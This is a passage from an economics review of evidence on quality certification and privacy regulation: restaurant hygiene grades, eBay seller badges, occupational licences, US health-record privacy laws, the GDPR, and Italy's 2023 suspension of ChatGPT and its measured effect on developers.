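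In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They reported that admissions in Los Angeles fell clearly relative to central and northern California but not relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading may have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the decline began in 1994, four years before grading. The supposed spillover was also already at full size in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had visited most of the county's more than 20,000 restaurants. This timing makes spillovers an unlikely explanation, and the Los Angeles health result should no longer count as evidence that grading works.

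Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, and say they have no evidence against them. Some newer evidence from New York City also supports a health effect. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that after the city introduced letter grades, salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. A change in the regional food supply could distort that comparison, as it did in California.

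### When a badge raises sales

eBay introduced its "Top Rated Seller" badge in 2009. In the United Kingdom, a seller needed at least 100 transactions or £2,000 of sales in the past year, 98 percent positive feedback, and an average of at least 4.6 out of 5 on detailed ratings. Very low ratings also had to be rare. Buyers could see a seller's averages but not how often an individual sale had gone badly wrong, so the badge gave them information that only eBay had.

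*Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2014) compares each eBay seller's listings with and without the badge, because sellers who have it are also better in other ways. eBay reviewed badges every month, and many sellers offered the same item under the same title and at the same price both with and without one. Across 16.3 million matched listings by 22,801 sellers, the badge raised the chance of a sale by an estimated 2.2 percentage points from a base of 27 percent, an increase of about 8 percent. Excluding the effect of a better position in search results, the increase was about 7 percent. Buyers would pay roughly 7 percent more for the same item from a seller with a badge.

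The average conceals a good deal of variation. Elfenbein and colleagues compared categories and sellers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of several characteristics:

- **Other certified sellers.** The badge's effect was a third smaller where 31 percent of listings had one than where 14 percent did.
- **The seller's own record.** The effect was 30 percent smaller for sellers with a high feedback score than for those with a low one.
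- **Concentration.** The effect was smaller in concentrated categories, by 10 to 47 percent depending on how the model measures concentration.

These patterns make sense if buyers use the badge to judge sellers they know little about. When most sellers in a category qualify, buyers can reasonably infer that the category is safe, and when a seller has thousands of satisfied customers, the badge adds little. Guarantees can also substitute for the badge. Elfenbein and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the badge mattered less on eBay's American site after eBay introduced a buyer protection programme.

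Elfenbein and colleagues estimate that the badge brought sellers an extra £26.8 million in sales in its first year, but some of this came from their rivals, and the study does not show how much total trade on eBay grew. When the share of listings with a badge in a category rose by 10 percentage points, a seller without one became 0.4 percentage points less likely to make a sale. For sellers who already had a badge, the drop was nearly twice as large. Wider certification therefore seems to have increased competition among good sellers, which is the opposite of what the entry-cost argument implies, although small sellers lost somewhat more than large ones.

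### What a stricter threshold did to entry

The badge puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because even a reliable seller cannot qualify without sales. Elfenbein and colleagues found that the badge helps sellers with short records most, but this applies only to sellers who have already made their first hundred sales or so. A stricter threshold would therefore seem to make entry harder still.

Making a seller badge harder to get appears to have increased entry on eBay. Before 2009, eBay gave some sellers "PowerSeller" status, which depended largely on sales volume. The Top Rated badge that followed was harder to get. In *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018) compared hundreds of product categories on eBay's American site, some where many sellers lost their badge and others where few did. Entry rose more where more sellers lost the badge. A larger share of the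 new sellers in those categories were very good or very poor, and a smaller share were in between.

Suppose, for example, that a category has 20 excellent sellers who complete 99 percent of sales without a problem, 40 decent ones who manage 96 percent, and 60 weaker ones who manage 90 percent. Buyers can see only whether a seller has a badge. At first the excellent and decent sellers have it, and then the marketplace restricts it to the excellent ones.

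| | Old threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers with the badge | 60 | 20 |
| Their average reliability | 97% | 99% |
| Sellers without the badge | 60 | 100 |
| Their average reliability | 90% | 92.4% |

Both averages rise although no seller has changed. A newcomer starts without a badge, and buyers now expect 92.4 percent reliability from such sellers instead of 90. A weak newcomer benefits from being grouped with better sellers for as long as it stays. An excellent newcomer benefits at the start and again when it earns the badge, because buyers now expect 99 percent from sellers with badges. A decent newcomer loses, because buyers would once have come to expect 97 percent from it and now continue to expect only 92.4. Entry therefore becomes more attractive to weak and excellent sellers and less attractive to decent ones.

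The extra entry is good for competition but only partly good for quality, since some of the new sellers are poor ones whom buyers trust more than they should. The effect also depends on buyers knowing that the threshold has changed. The entry finding comes from drafts dated 2018 and 2019. The journal version, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues' *Raising the Bar* (2023), focuses on the distribution of quality and the behaviour of existing sellers.

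A marketplace can also lower the barrier directly. In *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (2023), Hui, Liu and Zhang studied a field experiment in which a large e-commerce site added a badge that was easier to earn and relied less on a seller's history.

### Licences for home repairs

Occupational licences affect nearly 30 percent of American workers, including electricians, contractors and interior designers, according to NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses*. A licence sets a minimum standard that people must meet before they can legally do the work. Its defenders justify it in much the same way as minimum standards for products, as protection for customers who cannot judge the work.

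*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) tested both sides of this question on an online platform where homeowners post jobs and professionals bid for them. According to *Research* in the trade magazine JLC, the data cover more than a million requests in 2015 across hundreds of types of job. The platform checked licences itself and displayed the result. The date a licence appeared varied for reasons unrelated to customers' choices, so the researchers could test whether customers became more likely to hire a professional once their licence appeared.

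Customers gave little weight to licence status compared with review ratings and price, and a separate survey of consumers confirmed this. The 2024 published version of the paper by Farronato and colleagues adds some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. Similarly, a badge on eBay mattered less to sellers with a long record.

Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing. Stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or customers being more likely to use the platform again. States differ in many ways besides their licensing laws, so this comparison is weaker than the one based on when licences appeared. Still, the results are close to the entry-cost argument's prediction of fewer suppliers, higher prices and no visible gain for buyers.

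### Why badges and licences work differently

Suppose the government made the old badge in the example above compulsory. The 60 weaker sellers would have to leave, and the average reliability of those who remained would be 97 percent. The badge would no longer help buyers choose among them, since all of them would have it. Buyers might still gain, because removing the weaker sellers would lower the risk of a bad purchase. But they would also lose half the suppliers, including any who were cheap and good enough for a small job.

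Suppliers without a voluntary badge can stay in the market, and a newcomer can start trading while it builds a record. If a licence is required, a new firm has to get it before its first sale, when it has no income to pay for it.

Licensing may be useful even if customers respond weakly to licences. Homeowners may assume that anyone on a reputable platform is qualified, and so rely on the law without looking at the licence. That trust could raise demand for the whole trade, but a study of how customers choose between professionals would miss this effect. The comparison across states might detect it, but that comparison also includes the effect of higher prices, which reduce demand.

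Compulsory grading is an option between a badge and a ban. In the parts of Los Angeles County where posting was compulsory, every restaurant had to display its inspection result, but those with a C could stay open. Having several grades lets customers tell sellers apart, and no restaurant can leave its window empty, as it could if posting were voluntary.

### Failures that buyers never see

Restaurant hygiene is close to a credence good, because diners cannot inspect the kitchen and someone who falls ill two days later may not know which meal was responsible. Diners still responded to the grades, so people will act on a certificate for a quality they cannot check. But because they couldn't check, they also couldn't tell when an inspector had rounded an 89 up to an A. Even researchers with hospital records for the whole state have not been able to establish whether the grades reduced illness.

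eBay's way of certifying sellers would not help much with rare failures, because it relies on complaints. A seller with 400 recent sales could have at most two very low ratings. Take a product with a fault that harms one buyer in a thousand, and assume that every one of them complains. The expected number of complaints in 400 sales is 0.4, and the chance of two or fewer is about 99 percent. A product ten times safer would pass almost every time as well, so buyers could not use the badge to tell the two apart. They would learn from it about late deliveries and misleading descriptions, and might wrongly conclude that the product was safe.

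To catch rare faults, a certifier has to examine the product or how the seller makes it. Hygiene inspectors, for example, deduct five points for food at the wrong temperature without waiting for a customer to fall ill. This method works only if the certifier knows which conditions cause harm. Food scientists have long known this, but what to check in a new technology such as AI is much less certain.

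Invisible failures also limit what the licensing study can show. A homeowner can immediately judge whether an electrician was punctual, polite and cheap, but bad wiring may cause a fire ten years later, and by then nobody will connect it with the review. If strict licensing prevented many such fires, the benefit would not show up in ratings or repeat business. Farronato and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that stricter licensing does not improve the service customers can see, but weak evidence about hidden dangers, which are the best argument for licensing. Comparing records of fires and injuries in states with stricter and looser rules would be a fairer test.

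## Health-record privacy laws in American states

American states tightened and loosened their medical privacy laws at different times, and surveys record which hospitals bought electronic records and when, so researchers can measure adoption directly. Two studies of these laws seem to disagree. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2009) found that laws restricting the release of patient information reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by more than 24 percent. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) found that networks for sharing such records became more common in states that required patients' consent and also offered incentives, usually funding. In both cases, researchers could compare states with different laws. Johnson (2023) points out in *Economic research on privacy regulation*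 that a comparison group is much harder to find for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it took effect in all member states at once.

### Why one hospital's records depend on its neighbours

A hospital gets some benefits from electronic records on its own. In a draft of their paper, Miller and Tucker (2008) list shorter stays, less nursing time spent on administration and better use of medicines. Other benefits depend on whether other hospitals have bought systems too. If another hospital holds an emergency patient's file, doctors can call up her history and allergies only when both hospitals have systems that can exchange data. Economists call it a network effect when a technology becomes more valuable to each user as the number of users grows.

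Suppose a record system costs a hospital $10 million, saves it $8 million internally, and is worth another $1 million for each neighbouring hospital it can exchange records with. The hospital breaks even if two neighbours have systems. If the state then requires written authorisation for every disclosure, and the extra work uses up $600,000 of each $1 million, it needs five. A hospital with three such neighbours would gain $1 million by buying the system without the law, but lose $800,000 with it. If it doesn't buy, the system also becomes less valuable to the next hospital, so the fall in adoption can spread.

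Trust could reverse this if the law reassured enough patients to bring the hospital $800,000 in benefits. In a 2005 poll that Miller and Tucker cite, 70 percent of people were concerned about the privacy of electronic records, and respondents split almost evenly on whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

### Lower adoption under privacy laws

By 2002 about half of the states had a law that barred hospitals from disclosing patient information to outsiders without the patient's authorisation. Miller and Tucker compared hospitals in states with and without such laws, and also used 19 changes in the laws after 1996. Fifteen of these reduced protection, so the evidence from changes over time comes mostly from states that loosened their rules. According to a University of Virginia (2009) summary of the published study, adoption rose by 21 percent in states that removed their extra rules and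 by 11 percent over the same years in states that kept them.

The main difficulty in comparing states is that those with privacy laws were larger and richer. In the draft's simplest comparison, hospitals in these states were slightly more likely to have electronic records. The estimated effect became negative only when Miller and Tucker used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect the law but have no other connection with adoption. They used residents' sign-ups to the national "Do Not Call" list and state resistance to federal identity cards as signs that the public valued privacy. The resulting estimate is −0.62 on the model's scale with a standard error of 0.37, so the 95 percent interval just includes zero. The method also fails if people who dislike telemarketers are wary of digital records too, because hospitals might then have put off adopting them even without a law.

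The published version has firmer support. According to Miller's (2024) review of the field, *Privacy of Digital Health Information*, this version compares each hospital with itself over time, removes the national trend, and repeats the analysis with a different instrument, states' political representation. The effect stayed negative and significant.

As a further check, the draft examined stand-alone intensive-care monitors, which hospitals buy in similar numbers but which don't send data elsewhere. If privacy laws reduced adoption by making data exchange harder, they should have no effect on these monitors. The estimated effect was not distinguishable from zero, but it was about half as large as the one for records and very imprecise, so this check is weak.

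### How much came from the lost network benefit

In states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption raised the chance that a neighbouring hospital would adopt by about 7 percent. In states with a law, Miller and Tucker found no such effect. They conclude in their draft that the laws virtually eliminated the network benefit, which is probably too strong. The two estimates are 0.19 and −0.10, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.12, so the difference between them is 0.29 with a standard error of about 0.16. In another of their models, which combines all the data, privacy laws reduce the effect of a neighbour's adoption by only 27 to 32 percent. The lost network benefit still accounts for most of the fall in adoption in that model, and any separate effect of the laws is too small to detect.

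Hospitals' choice of software fits this explanation. They tended to buy systems compatible with those of nearby hospitals, but this tendency was a third weaker in states with a privacy law. For Meditech, a large vendor whose system exchanged data easily only with other Meditech systems, the tendency was two-thirds weaker.

Network effects usually favour the largest suppliers, but in the draft's estimates, privacy laws were associated with more purchases from small vendors that had made no commitment to compatibility. This matters for the entry-cost argument because the laws may have helped small software firms while shrinking the market as a whole. However, Miller and Tucker did not measure market concentration, and a market full of incompatible systems has drawbacks for patients.

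Lower adoption probably led to more deaths. Miller describes a later study, also with Tucker, that used records of every American birth and infant death over 11 years. A 10 percent increase in a county's adoption of basic electronic records was associated with 16 fewer newborn deaths per 100,000 live births. The reduction was largest for complicated pregnancies, and there was none in deaths that information could not have prevented, such as accidents. A rule that protects patients' privacy can therefore endanger their health by slowing the adoption of a useful technology.

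The laws may still have reassured some people, but Miller's interpretation is that reassurance had a small effect compared with the cost to hospitals. Hospitals decided whether to buy, and few patients choose a hospital for its software, so even a large gain in patients' trust might have had little influence on the decision.

### Consent rules combined with incentives

Adjerid and colleagues studied health information exchanges, organisations that let otherwise unconnected hospitals and doctors share records. Because exchanges supply a service, the study measures entry. Exchanges had both financial and privacy problems. One in Santa Barbara, California, began in 1999 and collapsed in 2007, and Miller and Tucker suggest that expensive privacy filters required by the state may have contributed.

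Adjerid and colleagues estimated how state laws changed the chance that a local health care market had an exchange, either planned or operating. Their data cover each market every six months from 2004 to 2009. The details are in Bhattacharya's seminar summary, *Adjerid et al 2016*, and in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care* (Simmons 2016).

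| State law | Effect on exchanges |
|---|---|
| Privacy rules without incentives | Fewer planned and operating |
| Incentives without privacy rules | No measurable gain |
| Incentives and privacy rules, but no consent requirement | Little or no gain |
| Incentives and a consent requirement | 11 percent net increase in operating exchanges |

Bhattacharya gives a larger figure, 23 percent, for operating exchanges under the combination, and 47 percent for planned ones. The 11 percent is presumably the net effect after subtracting the negative effect of the privacy rules.

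Adjerid and colleagues think that the two policies removed different obstacles. Incentives paid for setting up an exchange and complying with privacy rules, and the consent requirement made the exchange acceptable to patients who would have objected to automatic sharing. In the hospital example above, a grant of $800,000 would cover the shortfall that the law created. But incentives worked less well without privacy rules, which suggests that money was not the only obstacle.

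The estimates also rest on few exchanges. A 2006 survey that Miller and Tucker cite found only 26 fully operational exchanges in the country, and an exchange can operate without carrying much data.

### Trust, money or the kind of state

In the study by Adjerid and colleagues, the best evidence for trust is that exchanges in states with both policies reported fewer problems with privacy concerns. These reports came from the exchanges, not from patients. They might reflect patients' trust, but they might also mean that managers and their lawyers worried less once a statute settled what consent they needed.

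Patients' choices under different consent rules give some indication of how much distrust there was. *Opt-In Consent Policies*, a study of 2016 data on American hospitals, cites participation of only 19 percent where patients had to opt in and over 95 percent where they were included unless they opted out. If distrust had been the main obstacle, many more patients would have opted out. Most probably kept the default without thinking much about it, so high participation under opt-out rules is not evidence of trust either. A consent requirement may therefore have mattered more to privacy campaigners, legislators and hospital lawyers, who could block an exchange, than to the typical patient.

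Legal certainty, rather than trust, could plausibly explain any benefit from consent laws. *Opt-In Consent Policies* (2020) points out that hospitals often have to behave as cautiously as possible when a state has no consent law, so any clear law might help. But it also found that hospitals in opt-in states were 7.8 percentage points more likely than those in opt-out states to report that complex regulations made it hard to tell whether they could share data, which counts against this explanation for opt-in laws. It detected no difference in how many patient transfers came with an electronic record, though those figures came only from hospitals that had already met a federal standard for exchange.

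The study's estimates don't support its suggestion that opt-in laws burdened less advanced hospitals more, which would fit the entry-cost argument. The estimated difference was 7.7 points among less advanced hospitals and 8.0 among the others, and only the first was statistically significant because it was more precise.

The period from 2009 allows a better test of the subsidy, because the federal government allocated about $30 billion that year to encourage electronic records, and hospitals in every state could get money whatever their state's privacy law. *The Role of State Policy in Fostering Health Information Exchange* (Bronsoler, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) compared changes in state law from 2009 to 2015 with changes in the kinds of data that over 2,500 hospitals could share outside their own systems. Sharing rose by 16 percent where states included patients by default and let them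 opt out. Each additional state measure on funding or liability was associated with a 4 percent rise.

So once federal money was available everywhere, the less burdensome form of consent was associated with more sharing. This is hard to explain if exchanges succeeded because patients had more control. It fits the earlier result if a consent requirement helps an exchange get approved but limits how much hospitals use it afterwards. Bronsoler and colleagues acknowledge that legislators also responded to the spread of exchanges, so part of the association may reflect the effect of exchange use on the laws.

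The result could also reflect differences between the states that passed both policies and those that didn't. A legislature that funds an exchange and then works out consent rules for it is probably more committed than one that only announces a grant. It may also have better organised hospitals, or have consulted them first. The model Adjerid and colleagues used controls for permanent differences between places, but not for a temporary rise in political commitment that produced both the law and the exchange. Their additional checks make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. Of the three explanations, the subsidy alone fits worst, and the evidence cannot separate the effect of patients' trust from that of the states' commitment.

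### When patients make the decision

Trust has a clearer effect when patients themselves decide whether to use a service. Miller's review describes a study of genetic testing for cancer risk, based on surveys of more than 80,000 people in 2000, 2005 and 2010. States had three kinds of genetic privacy law, with different results:

- Where companies needed a person's consent before passing on genetic data, more people took a test.
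- Where people had to receive a detailed warning about privacy risks, fewer did, largely because fewer hospitals offered testing.
- Bans on discrimination by employers or insurers had no detectable effect.

The rule that increased genetic testing closely resembles the hospital laws that reduced the adoption of electronic records, since both require a patient's authorisation before data is shared. A genetic test is useful to the patient even if the result never leaves the clinic, whereas much of the value of electronic hospital records comes from sending them elsewhere. The patient also decides whether to take the test, so reassurance about privacy can directly change that decision. The finding on testing is less certain than the size of the survey suggests, because under 1 percent of the population had taken a test.

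People often say they most fear discrimination by employers and insurers, so the failure of the bans is surprising. Miller suggests that people doubted they could detect illegal discrimination or enforce their rights.

Miller also cites a study that found evidence that people were more willing to get vaccinated against COVID-19 when they had the right to remove identifying details from the vaccine registry.

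### Rules that release data

Some privacy laws increase the flow of information. Hospitals may want to keep records from competitors to make it harder for patients to leave. Miller reports that hospitals in larger systems shared less data with outsiders, even though they had better technology and shared more internally. When states capped what providers could charge patients for copies of their paper records, hospitals adopted more electronic records. Such a law protects patients by giving them access to their data, without the costs of a ban on disclosure.

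The number of layers of rules may matter as much as their strictness. *The impacts of multiple privacy regulations and national security infrastructure* (Shrivastava, Han and colleagues, 2024) analysed a survey of more than 1,350 hospitals in 31 European countries. National privacy rules were associated with more exchange of patient data, but additional regional and hospital rules more than cancelled the benefit. The survey did not follow hospitals through a change in the law, so hospitals that already shared data easily may simply have been in countries with clear national rules. In the United States, *Legal Barriers to the Growth of Health Information Exchange* (Mello, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2018) found that legal obstacles had eased over the previous decade, but differences between states' consent requirements remained a challenge.

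Miller and Tucker measured purchases by hospitals, while Adjerid and colleagues measured the creation of exchanges, so their findings can both be right. Both studies found that privacy rules without incentives reduced adoption. The increase under the combined policy is therefore evidence for funding an exchange and requiring consent together. A government that adopted only the consent rule should expect fewer exchanges.

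## How users responded to European data protection rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles data about people in the EU. The American health laws mostly changed what hospitals had to do, while the GDPR also gives users rights and choices. This makes it a better test of whether legal protection leads people to trust digital services and use them more. There is little sign that the GDPR had this effect. Customers of one telecom company agreed to share more data when the company asked properly, but Norwegian students felt no more in control than before, and websites recorded less traffic from Europe.

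### What the regulation requires

The GDPR treats any information that relates to a person as personal data, including the identifier in a browser cookie. EU residents can see the data a firm holds about them, correct it, delete it, move it to another firm, and object to its use and to automated decisions about them. A firm needs one of six legal grounds to use the data. Consent is the best known, but a shop may also use an address to fulfil a contract to deliver a parcel, and a firm may rely on a "legitimate interest" if this does not override the person's privacy.

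A firm that relies on consent must get it through a clear act, such as ticking a box, and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The firm must ask separately for each purpose, name every outside company that will receive the data, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. It should not make a service conditional on data that the service does not need. Firms must report data breaches within 72 hours. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

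The law therefore combines minimum standards with disclosure rules. Data protection is also close to a credence good, because people who read a privacy notice still can't see what the firm does with their data. They have to rely on regulators to check, and regulators were slow to start. Johnson counts 1,279 published fines by September 2022, most for 10,000 euros or less, and reports that regulators fined no websites or advertising technology firms over their tracking practices until the end of 2020. In May 2018, websites cut the number of outside companies they let collect data, but the number returned to its old level within months.

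### Customers who could choose what to share

The most favourable evidence comes from *Consumer Consent and Firm Targeting After GDPR* (Godinho de Matos and Adjerid, 2022), which reports a field experiment at a large telecom provider with operations in Europe. The experimental design made a comparison country without the GDPR unnecessary. When the company asked for consent in the way the law requires, more customers agreed to share various types of data for various uses, but customers generally continued to refuse permission for more sensitive data and for uses that had little to do with the service.

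These customers seem to have thought about what they were agreeing to, unlike most patients in the American record exchanges, who apparently kept the default they were given. But higher consent does not necessarily mean greater trust, because some customers may have been willing to share all along and said yes once the company asked them clearly.

After customers gave the new permissions, sales also rose, marketing messages worked better, and more households committed to contracts. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid's further analysis suggests that these gains came from targeting, because the company could now direct offers at the households most likely to accept them. So trust may have helped the company get the data, but advertising produced the extra sales. The households were already customers, so the experiment is better evidence about sharing data than about taking up a new service.

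In *The Bright Side of the GDPR*, Choe, Matsushima and Shekhar (2025) used a mathematical model to work out when such a law would bring in new users. In the model, one firm sells an online service to people who differ in how much they value it and how much they dislike sharing their data. Before the GDPR, anyone who wants the service has to share data. Afterwards, people can buy it without sharing, or share and get an extra benefit. Some people who had stayed away to protect their privacy then join.

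Whether total use rises depends on how the firm earns its money. A firm that earns most of it from fares or subscriptions charges a high price, so many potential customers don't use the service, and the law leads some of them to start. A firm that relies mainly on data keeps its price low to attract as many people as possible, so it has few new users left to gain. Once some of its customers stop sharing data, it also has less reason to keep the price low.

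Choe, Matsushima and Shekhar (2023) use an example with four consumers to illustrate this in a working paper. Two value the service at 3 euros and two at 2 euros. In each pair, one person doesn't mind sharing data, and the other dislikes it as much as losing, say, 0.75 euros. Serving them costs the firm nothing, and the benefit for sharing is tiny. The table gives the firm's most profitable price when data is worth nothing to the firm and when each person's data is worth 2 euros to it.

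| Value of one person's data to the firm | Law | Price | Buyers | Buyers who share data | Firm's profit | Gain to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | Before | €2.00 | 3 | 3 | €6.00 | €1.25 |
| €0 | After | €2.00 | 4 | 2 | €8.00 | €2.00 |
| €2 | Before | €1.25 | 4 | 4 | €13.00 | €3.50 |
| €2 | After | €2.00 | 4 | 2 | €12.00 | €2.00 |

When data is worthless, the fourth consumer does not buy before the law, because the service is worth only 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 euros to her. The firm could attract her by cutting its price to 1.25 euros, but it would then earn 4 × 1.25 = 5 euros instead of 6. After the law she buys without sharing her data, and both the firm and consumers gain. When data is valuable, the firm has already cut its price before the law to get her data. The law lets her keep her data, so the firm raises its price. No new consumers join, and both the firm and consumers as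 a group are worse off. In the full model, the price rises in both cases, and use can also fall in the second.

Choe and colleagues expect businesses such as Uber and Netflix to gain from the GDPR, and navigation and weather apps to lose. Their model gives no clear prediction for an AI company that charges a subscription and also trains its models on customers' chats, because it earns from both payments and data. The result also holds only if people can effectively refuse to share their data, which Choe and colleagues say may not be the case even under the GDPR. The extra demand comes more from control than from trust, since reluctant customers join because they can give up less data, and they need to trust the firm only to respect their refusal.

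### Awareness and the value of a right

Presthus and Sørum surveyed Norwegian university students every year from 2018 to 2020. According to Johnson, they found no increase in general awareness of privacy or in the control students felt they had over their data. The surveys showed no sign of the growing confidence that lawmakers hoped for, but they could have missed a small change because they used a fresh sample each year in one country. Publicity about the new law may also have raised awareness before the first survey.

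Some of the privacy gains were not visible to users. In the law's second year, European firms' data storage on Microsoft's cloud service fell by 26 percent relative to American firms', which probably reduced the damage a breach could do.

Before the GDPR applied, Polish university students indicated that they valued the new rights. Sobolewski and Paliński asked them to choose between hypothetical services with different rights and prices, and inferred from their choices what each right was worth to them. Johnson reports a total of 6.50 euros per person per month. The rights to have data deleted and to object to profiling were worth about the same as the extended right to information. The estimate for the right to move data to another firm was negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the other three rights must average at least 2.17 euros each.

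This figure is a weak measure of what the GDPR is worth to Europeans. Students who don't have to pay may name amounts they would not spend, and Polish students are not typical of Europeans. It also leaves out any costs firms passed on in higher prices. Johnson cautions against assuming that consumers use their new rights on any economically meaningful scale. A right can still be worth something to people who never use it, as insurance is, but few of them are likely to start using a service because of it.

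### Missing records and missing visitors

Data on what people did are harder to interpret, because the GDPR also changed what researchers could observe. In *Regulating Privacy Online*, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024) studied 1,084 online firms that used Adobe Analytics, a tool that counts website visits and sales. They compared the change around May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, with the change at the same sites a year earlier. Recorded page views and recorded revenue from EU users both fell by 12 percent after the GDPR took effect.

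A user who refuses to let a site record her visit looks the same in these data as a user who never came. *The online impact of privacy regulation*, an early presentation of the research by Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2019), sets this out as an equation:

recorded use = actual use × share recorded

Very different changes in actual use can therefore produce the same fall of 12 percent:

| | Actual visits | Share recorded | Recorded visits |
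|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Some users refuse recording | 100 | 88% | 88 |
| Some users leave | 88 | 100% | 88 |
| Some refuse and some leave | 95 | 92.6% | 88 |
| More refuse, but use grows | 104 | 84.6% | 88 |

Goldberg explains that the law would be giving people privacy if all the missing visits were refusals, but would be damaging the online economy and doing little for privacy if they were all lost visits.

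Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2022) could not observe the two parts separately, so they calculated limits on how much each could have contributed. The GDPR made personalised advertising and marketing emails more expensive, so it should have reduced actual visits from people who click on them. They report small reductions in page views and revenue from these visitors, and add that the effects may grow as enforcement and compliance increase.

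In an early draft covering 1,508 firms, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver found a fall of about 10 percent. They reported that users who remained in the data spent as long on a site and viewed as many pages per visit as before. The fall therefore came from users who disappeared from the records. This fits well with users refusing consent, but some may have stopped visiting.

Goldberg and colleagues can therefore trace only a small loss of use to a cause, which was weaker marketing rather than lost trust. They have no evidence that people used websites more, although the last row of the table shows how users refusing consent could hide a modest increase.

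Aridor, Che and Salz studied which users refused data collection. According to Johnson, their data came from a company that predicts what visitors to travel websites will buy and shows them offers. They compared European travel sites with travel sites outside the EU. After the GDPR, the company received data on fewer users, and the remaining users had longer search histories.

The average history became longer partly because some of the people who refused consent had already been deleting their cookies. Someone who deleted her cookies after each of four visits appeared in the data as four users with one visit each. When she refused consent, all four disappeared, which raised the average although nobody had changed how they searched. People who like a site may also be more willing to browse it and to consent, which would have the same effect.

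These cautious users are the people most likely to use sites more if regulation increases trust, yet they were already using travel sites before the GDPR gave them a right to refuse. Distrust had changed how they used the sites but had not kept them away. The GDPR made it easier for them to protect themselves, which is a real benefit but does not increase use.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR to shut ChatGPT out of the Italian market. OpenAI had released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and on 20 March a data breach affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated. It objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it collected their data or check users' ages, according to *Stop to ChatGPT by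 the Italian SA*, an English text of the announcement on the site CR-online. It also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train the system. ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy on 1 April.

On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. It wanted a notice that people would see before signing up, and an age gate. It also told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, by the publisher Privacy Laws & Business, lists the changes OpenAI had made by then:

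- People could object to the use of their data through an online form.
- A longer privacy policy was visible before registration.
- Returning Italian users saw a page with links to the policy and to a notice about training.
- People could ask OpenAI to erase information about them that they considered inaccurate.
- All European users could keep their chats out of the training data.

The age gate relied on the age that users typed in, so children could have passed it by entering a false one. Still, the order led to visible changes in the product within four weeks.

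The later fine achieved much less. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante (2024) found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying a legal basis, had not informed users properly and had no system for checking ages. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

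A year later the same court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main European base. In February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that base. The court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, and its judgment did not affect the 2023 suspension.

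According to *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, a 2026 commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period. Three years after the suspension, there was still no final ruling on whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. Cautious companies therefore lacked legal certainty on that question, and the European Commission had argued that providing legal certainty was one way rules would encourage use.

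### Developers' work during the ban

Italy's ban on ChatGPT became known for a reported 50 percent fall in the output of Italian software developers. The figure comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared over 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, France and Austria. It refers to the chance that a developer released a finished version of a program on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. This result applies only to users who listed an employer or other organisation, and only to the first two working days of the ban. The broader measures of output showed no significant change.

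Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and looks at four working days on either side of the ban. Overall output did not change significantly. The chance that a developer produced something on a given day rose by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.9 to 2.1.

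Developers responded differently depending on their experience, which the overall figure does not show. Those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Those who had joined earlier closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and small tasks), though this result is only borderline significant.

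Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had wasted beginners' time because beginners could not spot the errors, though they acknowledge that the tool may simply have been a distraction. Their result covers four days of work and ChatGPT as it was in early 2023. Developers had not lost all AI help, since GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout the ban. The larger study does not support the claim that the ban halved output.

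### Evasion and distrust

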